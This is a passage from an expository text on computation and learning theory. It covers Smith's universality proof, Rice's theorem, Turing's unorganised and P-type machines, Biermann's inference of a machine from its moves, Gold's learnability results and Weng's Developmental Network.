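Two days later, Smith conceded that some of his proposed definitions were too general, and wrote that a definition must ensure that universality "resides in the system in question" and not in the input or output mechanism. His own construction is still better than van Glabbeek's deliberately bad one, because the two-state machine has to work through the material on Smith's tape step by step, while van Glabbeek's tape already contains the answers. In *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that Smith had proved universality in a nontrivial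 sense, but complained that the prize rules did not specify which encodings were allowed or what counted as halting.

The machine is therefore universal only in what Rowland called "a generalized sense". Under Davis's definition, taken literally, it is not universal, because it never halts and so its halting set is empty. Smith's proof also does not show what the machine can do with a finite input on an otherwise blank tape, which is how Neary and Woods's 15-state machine starts.

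### How could anyone tell?

There is no general test for universality. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of the function a program computes, as opposed to how the program is written. For any such property that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No general test can determine whether a machine is universal, because such a test would solve the halting problem. For any program *p* and data *d*, we can build a machine Q that first ignores its own input and runs *p* on *d*. If that run finishes, Q goes back to its input and behaves as a universal machine. If it never finishes, Q never gets to its input and is not universal. Testing whether Q is universal would therefore show whether *p* halts on *d*.

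No finite set of test results can prove that a machine is universal. Suppose a machine gives the right result for a thousand programs, none of which runs for more than a million steps. A machine with room for only a few million symbols could do the same, then fail on the first program that needed more memory. A finite automaton that simply stored the thousand answers would also pass. Such tests can still reveal errors, and they may reassure an engineer who already knows the design.

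Rice's theorem still allows proofs that a particular machine is universal. The usual method is to choose a machine already known to be universal, represent its configurations in the new system, and check that the new system reproduces each of its rules. Neary and Woods's 15-state machine is convenient because its table has only 29 rules and one cell where it halts.

Suppose the new system is a computer program that keeps the state in one memory location, the head's position in another and the tape in the rest. Under one of the 29 rules, a machine in state 1 that reads c writes c, moves right and enters state 2. To check this rule, we set the state to 1, put a c under the head and run one cycle of the program. The square should still hold c, the position should have increased by one, and the state should be 2. We also have to know that the rest of the tape has not changed and could not have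 affected the result. This is clear if the program reads only the state, the position and the scanned square, and alters nothing else. If it is harder to see what a system reads and alters, we need a separate argument that the rest of the tape is unchanged and has no effect.

When all 29 rules have passed, the last check is that the system stops when it reads b in state 10. By mathematical induction, these thirty checks cover computations of every length, assuming memory never runs out. The first configuration is correct because we set it up that way. Whenever one configuration is correct, the next is too, because the move between them uses a rule we have checked. The representation must also be simple enough that it does none of the computing. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini applied this method to a language model.

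A failed check rules out only the proposed correspondence, and another might succeed. Proving that a machine is not universal requires a different kind of argument, such as Nozaki's halting test.

### Speed, reliability and intelligence

Universality does not depend on speed. The pilot version of the ACE could multiply about 20 times as fast as its closest competitor, but this did not let it compute more functions. At the other extreme, Wolfram admits that Smith's method turns all but the simplest programs into astronomically large code.

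Reliability is also a separate matter, because the definitions assume that the machine applies its rules without error. Suppose a device follows a universal table but gets one move in a million wrong, at random. It has about a 37% chance of completing a million moves correctly, and about one chance in 22,000 of completing ten million. Zuse's Z2 calculator did not work properly because he had saved money by using second-hand relays and had set their contact pressure too low, problems that a better design on paper would not have fixed.

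A universal machine need not be intelligent. The 15-state machine could run a chess program if someone supplied one in the right encoding, but its table contains nothing about chess and no procedure for writing such a program. Conversely, a system might play excellent chess but be unable to run any other program.

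## How did Turing propose to train a universal machine?

The ACE was universal by design. Turing also wanted "a machine that can learn from experience", as he told a London audience in his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*. That autumn he took leave from the National Physical Laboratory to work on the idea in Cambridge, and in the summer of 1948 he wrote up his results in the report *Intelligent Machinery*. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, called it a "schoolboy's essay", and it remained unpublished until 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death.

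Turing distinguished two ways of changing what a machine does. "Screwdriver interference" replaces some of its parts, while "paper interference" only gives it information. A new program is enough to change what a universal machine does. Turing thought people undergo paper interference all the time, especially from teachers. He therefore asked whether a teacher could turn a machine with very little initial organisation into a universal one.

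### Networks wired at random

Turing used the term "unorganised machine" for a machine built largely at random from standard parts. The simplest kind, the A-type, is a network of identical units. Each unit takes its inputs from two randomly chosen units, and a central clock makes all the units change state together. If the inputs are *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, the unit's next state is 1 − *xy*, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Logicians call this operation NAND, short for "not and". With enough NAND units, one can build a circuit for any function of a fixed number of 0s and 1s.

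One of Turing's examples has five units. Starting from 11001, their states become 11110, 01101, 00110 and 11101, then return to 00110, and the network alternates between 00110 and 11101 forever. Like any machine with a fixed memory, every A-type network left to itself ends up in a cycle. Turing considered these networks "about the simplest model of a nervous system" with randomly arranged neurons.

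A teacher has no convenient way to change the behaviour of an A-type network. Turing's B-type network adds to every connection a switch built from three more units of the same kind. Two of them, V and W, form a memory. Both of V's inputs come from W and both of W's come from V, so each unit takes the opposite of the other's previous state. The third unit receives W's state, *w*, and the connection's signal, *x*, and outputs 1 − *xw*.

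| V | W | What the switch sends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − *x*, the signal inverted |
| 1 | 0 | always 1, so the signal is blocked |
| same as W | same as V | inverted signal and constant 1, at alternate moments |

In the first two rows, V and W keep their states indefinitely. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, wrote that the alternation in the third row requires interference from moment to moment. Craig Webster, a former member of their Turing Project, objects in Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark* that the switch alternates by itself. Webster is right, because two units that each take the opposite of the other's state will flip together if they start in the same state.

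Turing suggested freeing one input on V and one on W so that a teacher could set the switch with outside signals, which are normally 1. Suppose the switch is open, with V at 0 and W at 1. If the teacher holds V's outside signal at 0 for two moments, V goes to 1 and then W goes to 0, which blocks the connection. If the teacher stops after one moment, both units are at 1 and the switch starts to alternate.

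### The flaw in the B-type network

Turing claimed that a B-type network with enough units could do any job, including that of a universal machine with a limited store, if its switches had the right settings. His only worked example has seven switches, set so that the network passes on a signal after four moments. He wrote that a formal proof of the general claim "might be of some interest" but that he was not giving it. In an introduction to Turing's report, Copeland (2004) takes this to mean that Turing had a proof, now lost. It is unclear from Turing's wording whether he had one. His general claim is false for B-type networks as he defined them.

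A unit that receives the signals *x* and *y* through two open switches gets them as 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*, so its next state is 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which is 1 whenever *x* or *y* is 1. If one switch is blocked, the unit repeats the other signal. A unit with its two switches is therefore only an OR gate, as Teuscher and Sanchez point out in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*. A network of OR gates, however large, can compute only whether at least one of some set of earlier signals was 1, so it cannot compute whether two signals were both 1 or whether exactly one of them was.

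Teuscher and Sanchez say that a B-type network cannot invert its input, while Copeland says that it cannot reproduce its input unchanged. They probably differ because they assume the input enters at different places. The network cannot invert an input that goes through a switch first, but if the input goes straight into a unit, the network can invert it and cannot reproduce it. In both cases, the network cannot compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

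The flaw is easy to repair. Copeland and Proudfoot put two switches in series on each connection. The two inversions cancel, so the signal passes unchanged and the units work as NAND gates again. Teuscher and Sanchez get the same effect with one switch and one extra inverting unit. Webster, in Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain*, leaves some connections without a switch.

These repairs remove the logical obstacle, but Turing's claim was about a network whose wiring is random and whose switches are the only thing a teacher can set. A universal circuit made of NAND gates needs particular wiring, and someone would still have to prove that a large random network contains it. Teuscher and Sanchez used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly breeds new candidates from the most successful ones, to train repaired networks of 100 units to classify twenty patterns of 16 by 16 dots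 as Xs or Os. The algorithm changed only the wiring for about 200 generations, with every switch open, and then changed only the switches. This worked, but they report that setting the switches generally fails if the wiring is badly chosen. In their other experiments, the evolved networks solved only the simpler classification problems in a reasonable time.

### The infant cortex

Turing was interested in random networks because he thought a baby's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, might be one. He proposed that "the cortex of the infant is an unorganised machine" and that training might turn it into "a universal machine or something like it".

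One of his reasons was that intellectual activities seemed to him too varied to have their own circuits, as breathing and sneezing do. French and English speakers differ because the linguistic parts of their brains have had different training. He also argued that genes could produce a random network more easily than the centre that controls breathing, because a random network needs few instructions. Webster adds that DNA has too little storage capacity to specify the position and connections of every neuron. Turing did not conclude from the ease of producing a random network that intelligent species should be common, because a wolf born with a human cortex would gain little from it unless other wolves could teach it.

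Turing also compared adult behaviour with that of a universal machine. An adult whose cortex had become exactly such a machine would carry out very complicated orders, even ridiculous ones, and would sink into a coma after finishing them. Turing admitted that most people are not like this, but he still found the resemblance "very great". He wanted to understand the step from infant to universal machine first, and then ask how that step could be modified to produce a more normal mind.

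The language example is good evidence that training organises much of the cortex, but much weaker evidence that the result is universal, since a system could learn French without being able to carry out an arbitrary program. The genetic argument suggests that an unorganised cortex would be easy to grow, but not that any realistic training could organise it. Turing had no training procedure for his B-type networks, so he could not test the idea on them.

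### Training by pleasure and pain

Turing did his training experiments on a different device, the P-type machine. It is a Turing machine without a tape, rather than a network of neurons, and its table has gaps that training fills in. If the machine has *N* states, then from state *s* it can go only to the state given by the remainder of 2*s* (choice 0) or 2*s* + 1 (choice 1) on division by *N*. In some states, a memory unit or an outside signal determines the choice. In the others, the machine at first chooses at random and tentatively enters the choice in its table. A pain signal then erases all tentative entries, while a pleasure signal makes them permanent. Turing suggested keeping the table on paper, with tentative entries in pencil and permanent ones in ink.

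His small example has five states. The machine performs action A in states 1 and 4, B in states 2 and 3, and C in state 5. It starts in state 3, performs B and happens to pick choice 0. Since 2 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, it goes to state 1, where it performs A, picks choice 1 and returns to state 3. Both choices are now in the table, so the machine keeps producing BABABA.

After the seventh action, the teacher gives a pain signal, which erases both entries. The machine then happens to pick choice 0 in states 1 and 2, and so reaches state 4. There, an outside signal controlled by the teacher determines the choice. The machine stays in state 4 and repeats A while the signal is 1, and moves to state 3 when the teacher changes it to 0.

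### Organising a universal machine

A P-type machine has some memory units of its own, but they are scattered at random, and Turing thought they would be hard to organise into a usable store. He therefore gave the machine a systematic external memory. This memory had a ring of 64 squares, which the machine could read and change one at a time, and a main store of 2^32 binary digits, or about 537 million bytes. The 32 even-numbered squares held an address in the main store, and the machine could read or overwrite the digit at that address. The machine itself had about 1,000 states.

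Turing reported that he had organised a machine of this kind, on paper, into a universal one. He did it in three stages:

1. He ran the machine for thousands of moments under continuous pain, varied the outside signals and observed its actions. Under continuous pain no tentative choice lasts, so the machine keeps wandering instead of settling into a cycle. From these observations he worked out how to tell which state the machine was in. Further runs with less pain showed him which states depended on outside signals, and, with more difficulty, which depended on memory units.
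2. He worked out which choices to make permanent so that the completed table would be the one he wanted.
3. He let the machine wander again, and gave pain after each wrong choice and pleasure after each right one. He also gave pain after irrelevant choices, which could otherwise have trapped the machine in a loop of states that had nothing to do with the task.

The finished machine had only one kind of instruction, which consisted of four addresses, P, Q, R and S, of 32 digits each. The machine read the digits *p* and *q* at P and Q, wrote 1 − *pq* at R and took its next instruction from S. This is the same NAND operation that the units of an A-type network perform. If the instructions are in the main store, a program can branch conditionally, as on the ACE, by overwriting the digits of an address S before the machine reads it.

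The report includes neither the completed table nor a record of the training, so the only evidence that the training worked is Turing's word. There is little reason to doubt it, because a teacher who knows the right entries would need about two attempts per entry on average, since a random choice between two options is right half the time.

However, the teacher had to know the machine's state and the correct choice at every point, and had designed the universal machine before the rewards began. Pleasure and pain only transferred that design into the table, one binary choice at a time. If the teacher could judge only the final result of a run with 20 random binary choices, each with a single right answer, about one run in a million would get them all right. Pain after the other runs would erase the right choices along with the wrong ones, so the machine would learn nothing from its failures.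 Turing's experiment therefore shows that a teacher can use rewards and punishments to install a universal table the teacher already has, but it gives no evidence that a learner could find one.

Turing called his technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not enough like the way a child learns. In 1950 he wrote that he had taught a "child-machine" a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland thinks he probably meant the P-type experiment. Turing had also hoped that a P-type machine would build old routines into new ones. For example, after learning to add, it could use addition in a later task.

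Turing found the work too laborious to continue by hand. He planned to simulate unorganised machines on an electronic computer, program "teaching policies" into it, let it run, and check on progress like an "inspector of schools". He seems never to have done this for neural networks. By the time he had a working computer, at Manchester, he had turned to modelling biological growth.

In 1954 at MIT, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley, who did not know of Turing's networks, ran the first computer simulations of neural networks. They adjusted the weights of the connections to train networks of up to 128 neurons to recognise simple patterns. Copeland and Proudfoot consider weights, or something equivalent, the key to finding training procedures that work. Training can change a weight slightly, whereas changing one of Turing's switches opens or blocks a whole connection.

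## What evidence is enough to infer a machine's rules?

When Turing trained his P-type machine, he knew which state it was in and which choice was right. Most learners have less information. The table lists five kinds of evidence about the sorting machine's run on BAA, from the most informative to the least.

| Evidence | What the learner sees | What it still has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
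| Every state and move | "State 1, read B, write B, move right, enter state 1", and ten more lines like it | Any rules that this run did not use |
| Moves without states | "Read B, write B, move right", and so on | How many states there are, and which moves start in the same state |
| Input and output | BAA and AAB | All the steps between them |
| Output alone | AAB | The input as well |
| Unlabelled experience | Marks appearing and changing | Which marks and changes belong to the computation at all |

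A learner that sees the machine's states only has to copy each move into the right cell of a table, as a network described in the next section does. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) compares a learner that sees only the moves to a student who watches a teacher write on a blackboard but cannot see what the teacher's neurons are doing.

### Reconstructing the sorting machine from its moves

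In 1972 the computer scientist Alan Biermann published an algorithm that infers a Turing machine from its moves alone. One of his test problems was the sorting machine. If we write each move as the symbol read, the symbol written and the direction, the evidence from BAA is:

`BBR ABL BBL __R BAR BBR ABL BBL AAR BAR BBR`

The algorithm goes through the moves in order, guesses which state each one leads to, and enters the resulting rules in a table. If a later move conflicts with a rule already in the table, at least one guess was wrong. The algorithm then returns to the latest guess that still has an untried alternative. With a limit of three states, and trying low-numbered states first, the search goes like this:

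1. The machine starts in state 1. The first guess is that move 1 leads back to state 1, which gives the rule `1BBR1`.
2. Move 2 cannot lead to state 1, because state 1 moves right on a B and move 3 goes left. It must lead to a new state, so the rule is `1ABL2`.
3. The next guess is that move 3 leads to state 1. Move 4 must then lead to state 3, because move 5 turns a B into an A and neither state 1 nor state 2 does that. If move 5 leads to state 1, moves 6 to 8 fit the table and put the machine in state 1 again. But move 9 leaves an A unchanged, and `1ABL2` replaces it with a B.
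4. The algorithm goes back to move 5. It could have led to state 2 or 3, but both have rules for B that conflict with move 6. The mistake must be earlier.
5. The algorithm now guesses that move 3 leads to state 2. Moves 4 and 5 give `2__R3` and `3BAR1`, and moves 6 to 8 fit. Move 9 adds `2AAR3`, since only state 3 can make move 10. The last two moves fit as well, and the machine ends in state 1 on a blank, where the table has no rule.

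These are the six rules of the sorting machine, and the search met only ten contradictions before finding them. With three states and three symbols, the machine's table has nine cells. Each cell is either empty or holds one of 18 rules (three symbols × two directions × three next states), so it has 19 options, and there are 19⁹ possible tables, or about 3.2 × 10¹¹. Biermann's program found the right one in just over three seconds. Checking the tables one by one at a million per second could take nearly four days.

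### How much a trace leaves open

Whether the evidence is enough to infer the rules depends largely on how many states the learner may use. With twelve states, it can give every move its own state and replay the run. That table fits the evidence perfectly but cannot sort BBA.

Even with three states, six different tables with six rules each reproduce all eleven moves. The sorting machine responds to a B in a different way in each of its three states, so every B in the trace reveals the state. For moves 1 and 3, the trace shows only that they lead to different states, which leaves three options for one and two for the other, giving six tables. Five of these are wrong, and each fails on some string of at most three letters. One turns a single A into a B, and another turns BB into BA. The search above reaches the correct table first only because it tries low-numbered states first. A second trace,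 on BBA, would eliminate the five wrong tables.

Biermann's program ran into failures with machines of four or more states. For machines with three symbols, adding a fourth state raises the number of possible rule tables to 25¹², or about 6 × 10¹⁶, nearly 200,000 times as many as with three states. The 15-state universal machine's table is one of 61³⁰ possible tables, or about 4 × 10⁵³.

The number of tables is only a rough guide to the difficulty, since backtracking rejects most of them without checking each one. The universal machine is also harder because its moves give the learner less information. States 1, 11, 12 and 15 all move right and leave the scanned symbol unchanged, whatever it is. A learner can distinguish these states only by what happens later, so it may make many more guesses based on a wrong one before it finds a contradiction.

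Biermann pointed out that the examples already contain the algorithm the program learns. Whoever supplies the eleven moves must have a method of sorting, and the program recovers that method. Similarly, a trace of a universal machine has to come from a universal machine, or from someone who can work through its steps. Learning from traces is still an advance on Turing's experiment, because the teacher doesn't have to know or reveal the learner's states.

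Papazov and Flammarion found a more general limit on learning from moves. A Turing machine's controller turns the sequence of symbols it reads into a sequence of symbols to write and directions to move, so learning it from moves is the same problem as learning a finite automaton that produces outputs. A learner can infer such an automaton quickly if it can see how the automaton responds to any sequence of symbols. In a Turing machine, however, earlier moves determine which symbols the head reads next, and the machine may not use some rules until it has run for a very long time.

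No algorithm can calculate from a machine's table how much evidence a learner will need, even if a helpful teacher chooses the examples. The proof uses the halting problem. We can build a machine that simulates any given program and does something new only if the program halts. To learn the new behaviour, the learner needs an example run that gets that far. If we could calculate a limit on how long the examples need to be, we could run the program up to that limit and find out whether it halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

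### Learning from inputs and outputs

A learner that sees only BAA and AAB doesn't know how many moves there were or what they were. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares this to learning mathematics from polished proofs without seeing the abandoned approaches behind them.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a definition of successful learning, called identification in the limit, that is still in use. The learner receives examples one at a time, each consisting of an input and the correct output, and every input eventually appears. After each example, the learner outputs a program as its current guess. It identifies the target function if, after finitely many examples, it outputs a correct program and never changes it again, though it need not be able to detect when this has happened. It learns a class of functions if it identifies every function in the class, whatever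 the order of the examples.

The simplest method is learning by enumeration. Suppose a program can list other programs, all of which halt on every input. After each example, the learner goes through the list from the beginning and picks the first program that agrees with all the examples so far. If the thousandth program is the first correct one, each of the 999 before it gives a wrong output somewhere. The examples eventually rule out all 999, and from then on the learner always picks the thousandth. Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, gives this as one of Gold's two main results: a learner exists for any class of total functions that a program can enumerate. A total function has an output for every input.

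For example, a learner can identify every function that some Turing machine computes in polynomial time. It lists every program with every polynomial time limit and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Papazov and Flammarion prove that this works for any class defined by a computable time limit of this kind. The method takes an enormous amount of work, because the number of machines with *n* states grows faster than exponentially in *n*, and the learner has to reject every wrong machine that comes before the right one.

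### Why no learner succeeds on every total function

Gold's other main result is that no learner can identify all total computable functions. Enumeration fails because no program can list always-halting programs that cover all these functions. If one could, we could define a function whose output for *n* is one more than the *n*th program's output for *n*. This function would be total and computable, but it would differ from every function on the list.

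That argument does not rule out other methods, but Gold's proof does. Any learner that is shown the target's outputs for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on will at some point guess a program *g*. The remaining outputs could all be 0 or all be 1. Both continuations give total computable functions, so a learner that can identify every such function must eventually get each one right. But *g* cannot be correct for both, so on at least one the learner must replace *g* after finitely many more examples.

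We simulate the learner on both continuations until it abandons *g* on one of them. We keep that continuation's outputs up to that point and repeat the procedure with the learner's new guess. Repeating this forever defines a total function, which is computable because the procedure calculates it. The learner changes its guess infinitely often on this function, so it never identifies the function.

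A different learner could identify this function by ignoring the examples and always outputting a program for it. Similarly, a system that always outputs the 15-state universal table "learns" that machine before seeing any evidence. Learnability is therefore a property of a class of targets, which is also how the University of Cambridge's lecture notes on languages, *Formal vs Natural part3*, define it. Showing that a system learned a universal machine from experience requires knowing what it would have learned from different experience. Biermann's algorithm does well by this standard, because moves from another small machine would have led it to another table.

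### What running times add

In Gold's setting, the learner cannot distinguish a slow program from one that never halts, so it cannot determine whether to reject a candidate program that is still running on an example input. Papazov and Flammarion show that even rough information about running time removes this obstacle. They imagine a robot that types inputs into a terminal and measures how many seconds each answer takes.

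The robot must also guess how many steps the hidden machine takes per second. It can list pairs of a program and a number *c*, and allow the program *c* steps for each second. It rejects a pair if the program gives a wrong answer or runs out of steps. Some pair passes every test, and the robot eventually settles on the first one that does. If the hidden machine is a Turing machine, the proof needs no further assumption. For other kinds of machine, it assumes that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computer with a limited slowdown.

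This result covers functions that have no output for some inputs, because the examples include only inputs on which the machine halts. It therefore applies to universal machines, which can't belong to any class with a computable time limit, because we could then solve the halting problem by waiting until the limit expired. So a learner that knows nothing about universal machines in advance can, in principle, find a program that gives the same answer as a universal machine wherever that machine halts. But the learner still works by enumeration, so the result proves that this kind of evidence is sufficient without giving a practical way to learn.

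### How many examples are enough?

Identification in the limit does not specify when a learner has seen enough examples. Schubert (1974), in *Representative Samples of Programmable Functions*, proved that every computable function has a finite set of examples that determines it, provided the learner prefers short programs. Every shortest program that fits this set, which he called a representative sample, computes the whole function.

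To prove this, suppose a shortest correct program has 100 characters. There are only finitely many programs of 100 characters or fewer. For each wrong one, add to the sample an input on which it fails, together with the correct output. No wrong program that short now fits the sample, so the shortest programs that do fit must be correct. A learner that sees more and more examples of the function will eventually have such a sample, whatever order they arrive in.

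However, the learner may not know that its sample is representative. Schubert also proved that no algorithm can compute, from a program, an upper bound on the length of its representative sample. If one could, we could write a program that computes its own bound and then gives an output too long to fit within it. Even a representative sample does not solve the learner's problem, because a shorter program that is still running on one of the examples may later halt with the right answer. In general, the learner can find the function's values only in the limit, by revising its guesses.

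A sample with no redundant examples contains fewer examples than there are programs at least as short as the shortest correct one. This limit can be astronomically large, but a learner that may make occasional mistakes needs far fewer examples. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, use a standard formula for a learner that picks any candidate consistent with random examples. If there are *N* candidates, the learner may be wrong on a fraction *ε* of inputs, and the whole procedure may fail with probability *δ*, then it needs at most

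(2/*ε*) × (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*))

examples. For Turing machines with *S* states that run for a fixed number of steps, this grows only like *S* log *S*, however long the runs are. For the 61³⁰ tables with 15 states and two symbols, with *ε* and *δ* both 1%, it comes to about 26,000 examples. A table that is wrong on 1% of inputs is so unlikely to pass 26,000 random tests that probably none of the 4 × 10⁵³ tables does so by luck. The learned machine might not be universal, though, since the 1% could include all the long computations.

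The formula gives the same number of examples whether the learner sees every step or only the final answers, but the work of finding a consistent table differs. If the examples show both states and moves, the learner can fill in the table cell by cell. If they show only answers, it has to search for a table that fits them, and even 26,000 examples don't guide that search.

Joshi and colleagues show that this difference can be large even for a simple system. The system generates bits one at a time, and each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last *d* bits reaches a threshold. Its answer is the last bit after a fixed number of steps. If the learner is given every bit, each one provides a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard methods can solve these inequalities in polynomial time. If it is given only the answers, no learner can succeed in polynomial time, assuming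 that certain cryptographic problems, such as inverting RSA encryption, are hard. This is because the weights can encode any circuit from a family powerful enough for cryptography, so an efficient learner could break the encryption. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar computational obstacle when the learner must predict each answer before receiving feedback.

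The same difficulty applies to Turing machines, because a table can have such a circuit built into it. Learning from answers can still work, since the proof concerns the hardest members of the class. Neural networks sometimes learn procedures this way, as a later section describes.

### Outputs alone and unlabelled experience

Outputs alone don't determine which function the learner should look for. The outputs AAB, AB and ABB could come from a sorting machine, or from a machine that copies its input and happens to receive sorted strings. More sorted outputs would not distinguish between the two machines.

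Gold studied a related problem in which the learner must identify a language from sentences that belong to it, without seeing any that don't. He proved that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. To identify the infinite language, the learner must settle on it after finitely many sentences. But those sentences also form a finite language, and if that is the target, the learner will only see the same sentences repeated and never correct its guess. An input-output example avoids this problem because it excludes every other output for that input.

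Unlabelled experience also doesn't come divided into symbols and moves. Biermann's program received evidence already sorted into what the head read, what it wrote and which way it moved. In their study of learning from moves, Papazov and Flammarion also assume that the learner knows it is watching a Turing machine with a particular kind of tape. Someone watching a film of a person rearranging lettered cards would first have to decide whether a pause is a step, whether a glance to the left counts as a move, and where one problem ends and the next begins. Different decisions would produce different traces from the same film, and those traces may fit different machines.

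## Can a Developmental Network learn a universal machine from a teacher?

Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, claims that a neural network he calls a Developmental Network (DN) can learn a universal Turing machine by observing a teacher that runs one, and can then program itself. *Brain as an Emergent Finite Automaton* (Weng, 2015) presents proofs that a DN can learn any finite automaton, one transition at a time and without errors. *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes* (Weng, 2018) extends the claim to universal machines and to "auto-programming", in which a brain or machine generates its own procedures for anything from tying shoelaces to writing a computer program. *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes* (Weng, 2020) proposes auto-programming as a criterion for whether a machine can learn consciously.

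A Developmental Network (DN) can store a universal machine's table, because the table is small and the teacher demonstrates every entry. The argument that a DN can program itself is much weaker.

### From a Turing machine to a network

A Turing machine's rule gives a symbol to write, a direction and a next state, whereas a finite automaton's rule gives only a next state. Weng's *Brains as Naturally Emerging Turing Machines* removes this difference by combining the three outputs into one larger state. For instance, after its first move on BAA, the sorting machine is in the larger state "state 1, wrote B, moved right". The controller is then a finite automaton that takes the symbol under the head as its input. This only restates the usual description of a Turing machine as a finite automaton with a tape, but it means that a network able to learn any finite automaton can learn any such controller.

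The state of an ordinary finite automaton is internal, so a teacher cannot demonstrate it. Weng therefore requires the automaton to output its whole state as an action. He argues that this loses nothing, because people can express all their knowledge and skills through actions such as talking or riding a bicycle.

He also replaces symbols with patterns, which are lists of numbers such as the pixel values of a camera image or the signals sent to a robot's motors. A symbol has a meaning only in the programmer's documents. A driver who enters a country with unfamiliar road signs can pull over and learn them, but a program with a fixed list of signs has no entry for them.

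Finally, the physical world replaces the tape. The machine reads the world through its sensors and writes on it by acting. Weng calls the result GENISAMA, for grounded, emergent, natural, incremental, skulled, attentive, motivated and abstractive. The first three mean that the patterns come from real sensors and actions rather than a programmer's encoding. An incremental network uses each observation once and then discards it, and a skulled one has internal connections that nobody can adjust directly. An attentive network responds to the relevant part of a scene. Pain, pleasure and novelty affect how a motivated network learns. An abstractive network forms general concepts, such as "dog" wherever the dog appears.

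### How the network stores a rule

A DN has three areas. Area X holds the current sensory pattern, and area Z holds the pattern of actions, which includes the state. Area Y lies between them and consists of hidden neurons. A teacher can set the patterns in X and Z but cannot access Y.

Each hidden neuron stores one pairing of a state pattern **t** with an input pattern **b**. When the current state is **z** and the current input is **x**, the neuron computes the score

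(**t** · **z**) / (‖**t**‖ ‖**z**‖) + (**b** · **x**) / (‖**b**‖ ‖**x**‖)

Each term multiplies two patterns number by number, adds up the products and divides by the patterns' lengths. The result is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction and less otherwise, so a perfect score is 2. In its simplest form, the network then learns a rule as follows:

1. The hidden neuron with the highest score fires, and all the others stay silent.
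2. If the best score is below 2, the pairing is new. The network adds a hidden neuron, copies the two current patterns into its weights and lets it fire instead.
3. The teacher sets Z to the next state. The network links the hidden neuron that has just fired to every Z neuron that is active in the new pattern.
4. When the same pairing occurs again, the same hidden neuron wins and produces the next state through these links, without the teacher.

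The links form by Hebbian learning rather than gradient descent. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. The weight from a hidden neuron to a Z neuron is the fraction of the Z neuron's firings that came just after that hidden neuron fired. Each hidden neuron also keeps a running average of the patterns for which it has won. On its *n*th win, the new pattern contributes 1/*n* of the average, so the first pattern completely replaces the neuron's random initial weights.

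### Learning logical AND

Weng illustrates the method with a finite automaton that evaluates expressions such as T ∧ F ∧ T ∧ T, where T means true, F means false and ∧ means "and". An expression is true only if all its parts are true. The automaton has six states and reads the three symbols from left to right. The numbers in brackets are the patterns Weng chose arbitrarily to stand in for images and muscle signals.

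| State | Reads T (010) | Reads F (011) | Reads ∧ (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start (001) | true | false | invalid |
| true (010) | invalid | invalid | true-and |
| false (011) | invalid | invalid | false-and |
| true-and (100) | true | false | invalid |
| false-and (101) | false | false | invalid |
| invalid (110) | invalid | invalid | invalid |

A teacher now runs the automaton on T ∧ F ∧ T ∧ T, and the network observes each state and input.

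| Move | State and input | Hidden neuron that fires | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | start, T | 1 (new) | true |
| 2 | true, ∧ | 2 (new) | true-and |
| 3 | true-and, F | 3 (new) | false |
| 4 | false, ∧ | 4 (new) | false-and |
| 5 | false-and, T | 5 (new) | false |
| 6 | false, ∧ | 4 | false-and |
| 7 | false-and, T | 5 | false |

The network needs the teacher's help for the first five moves and gets the last two right without it. The complete table has 18 cells, so the network never needs more than 18 hidden neurons. Eight are enough to evaluate well-formed expressions of any length, including ones much longer than any the teacher showed it, because the other ten cells deal with mistakes such as two ∧s in a row.

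However, the network cannot work out a missing rule. Suppose it has room for only the five hidden neurons above and receives an F in the start state. Neuron 1, which stores "start, T", scores 1.71 because it matches the state exactly and the pattern for F shares an active digit with the pattern for T. Neuron 5 has the next highest score, 1.41, so neuron 1 wins and the network classifies F as true.

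Similar patterns would call for the same response more often with real images than with Weng's arbitrary digits. His later network, DN-2, also screens out neurons that match badly on one part before adding up the scores. But the teacher has not demonstrated the missing rule here, and similarity gives only a guess at what it should be.

### How many neurons would a universal machine need?

The 15-state universal machine described earlier has 30 table cells, of which 29 contain rules and one halts the machine. A DN that attends only to the state and the scanned symbol could store the whole table in 30 hidden neurons, one per cell. The teacher would have to demonstrate each cell once.

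The number would be higher if the network also matched the other parts of Weng's larger state, which are the last symbol written and the last direction. Machines often reach the same state in several ways, and the network would treat these as different pairings. The 29 rules have 22 different combinations of symbol, direction and next state. Either symbol could come next, so there are at most 44 pairings, plus one or two for the start. Weng notes in his proof that the controller doesn't need to attend to the last symbol or direction, which brings the number back to 30.

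The thirty checks for whether a computer program simulates this machine would also work for the network. The network would pass if its sensors reliably distinguished the two symbols and it wrote and moved correctly. It would still need an unlimited tape. Without one, a network with a fixed number of neurons is a finite automaton, and Weng says it can represent any agent with a finite memory.

### Weng's theorems

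Weng gives a proof of his Theorem 1, that the controller of a Turing machine is a finite automaton. He calls his proofs of Theorems 2, 3 and 4 sketches.

According to Theorem 2, a DN with enough neurons makes no errors on any transition it has learned from a teacher. The proof sketch relies on the 2015 theorems about finite automata and replaces whole patterns with the parts the network attends to. The result is easy to believe for patterns without noise, since each pairing has its own neuron and only that neuron gets a perfect score.

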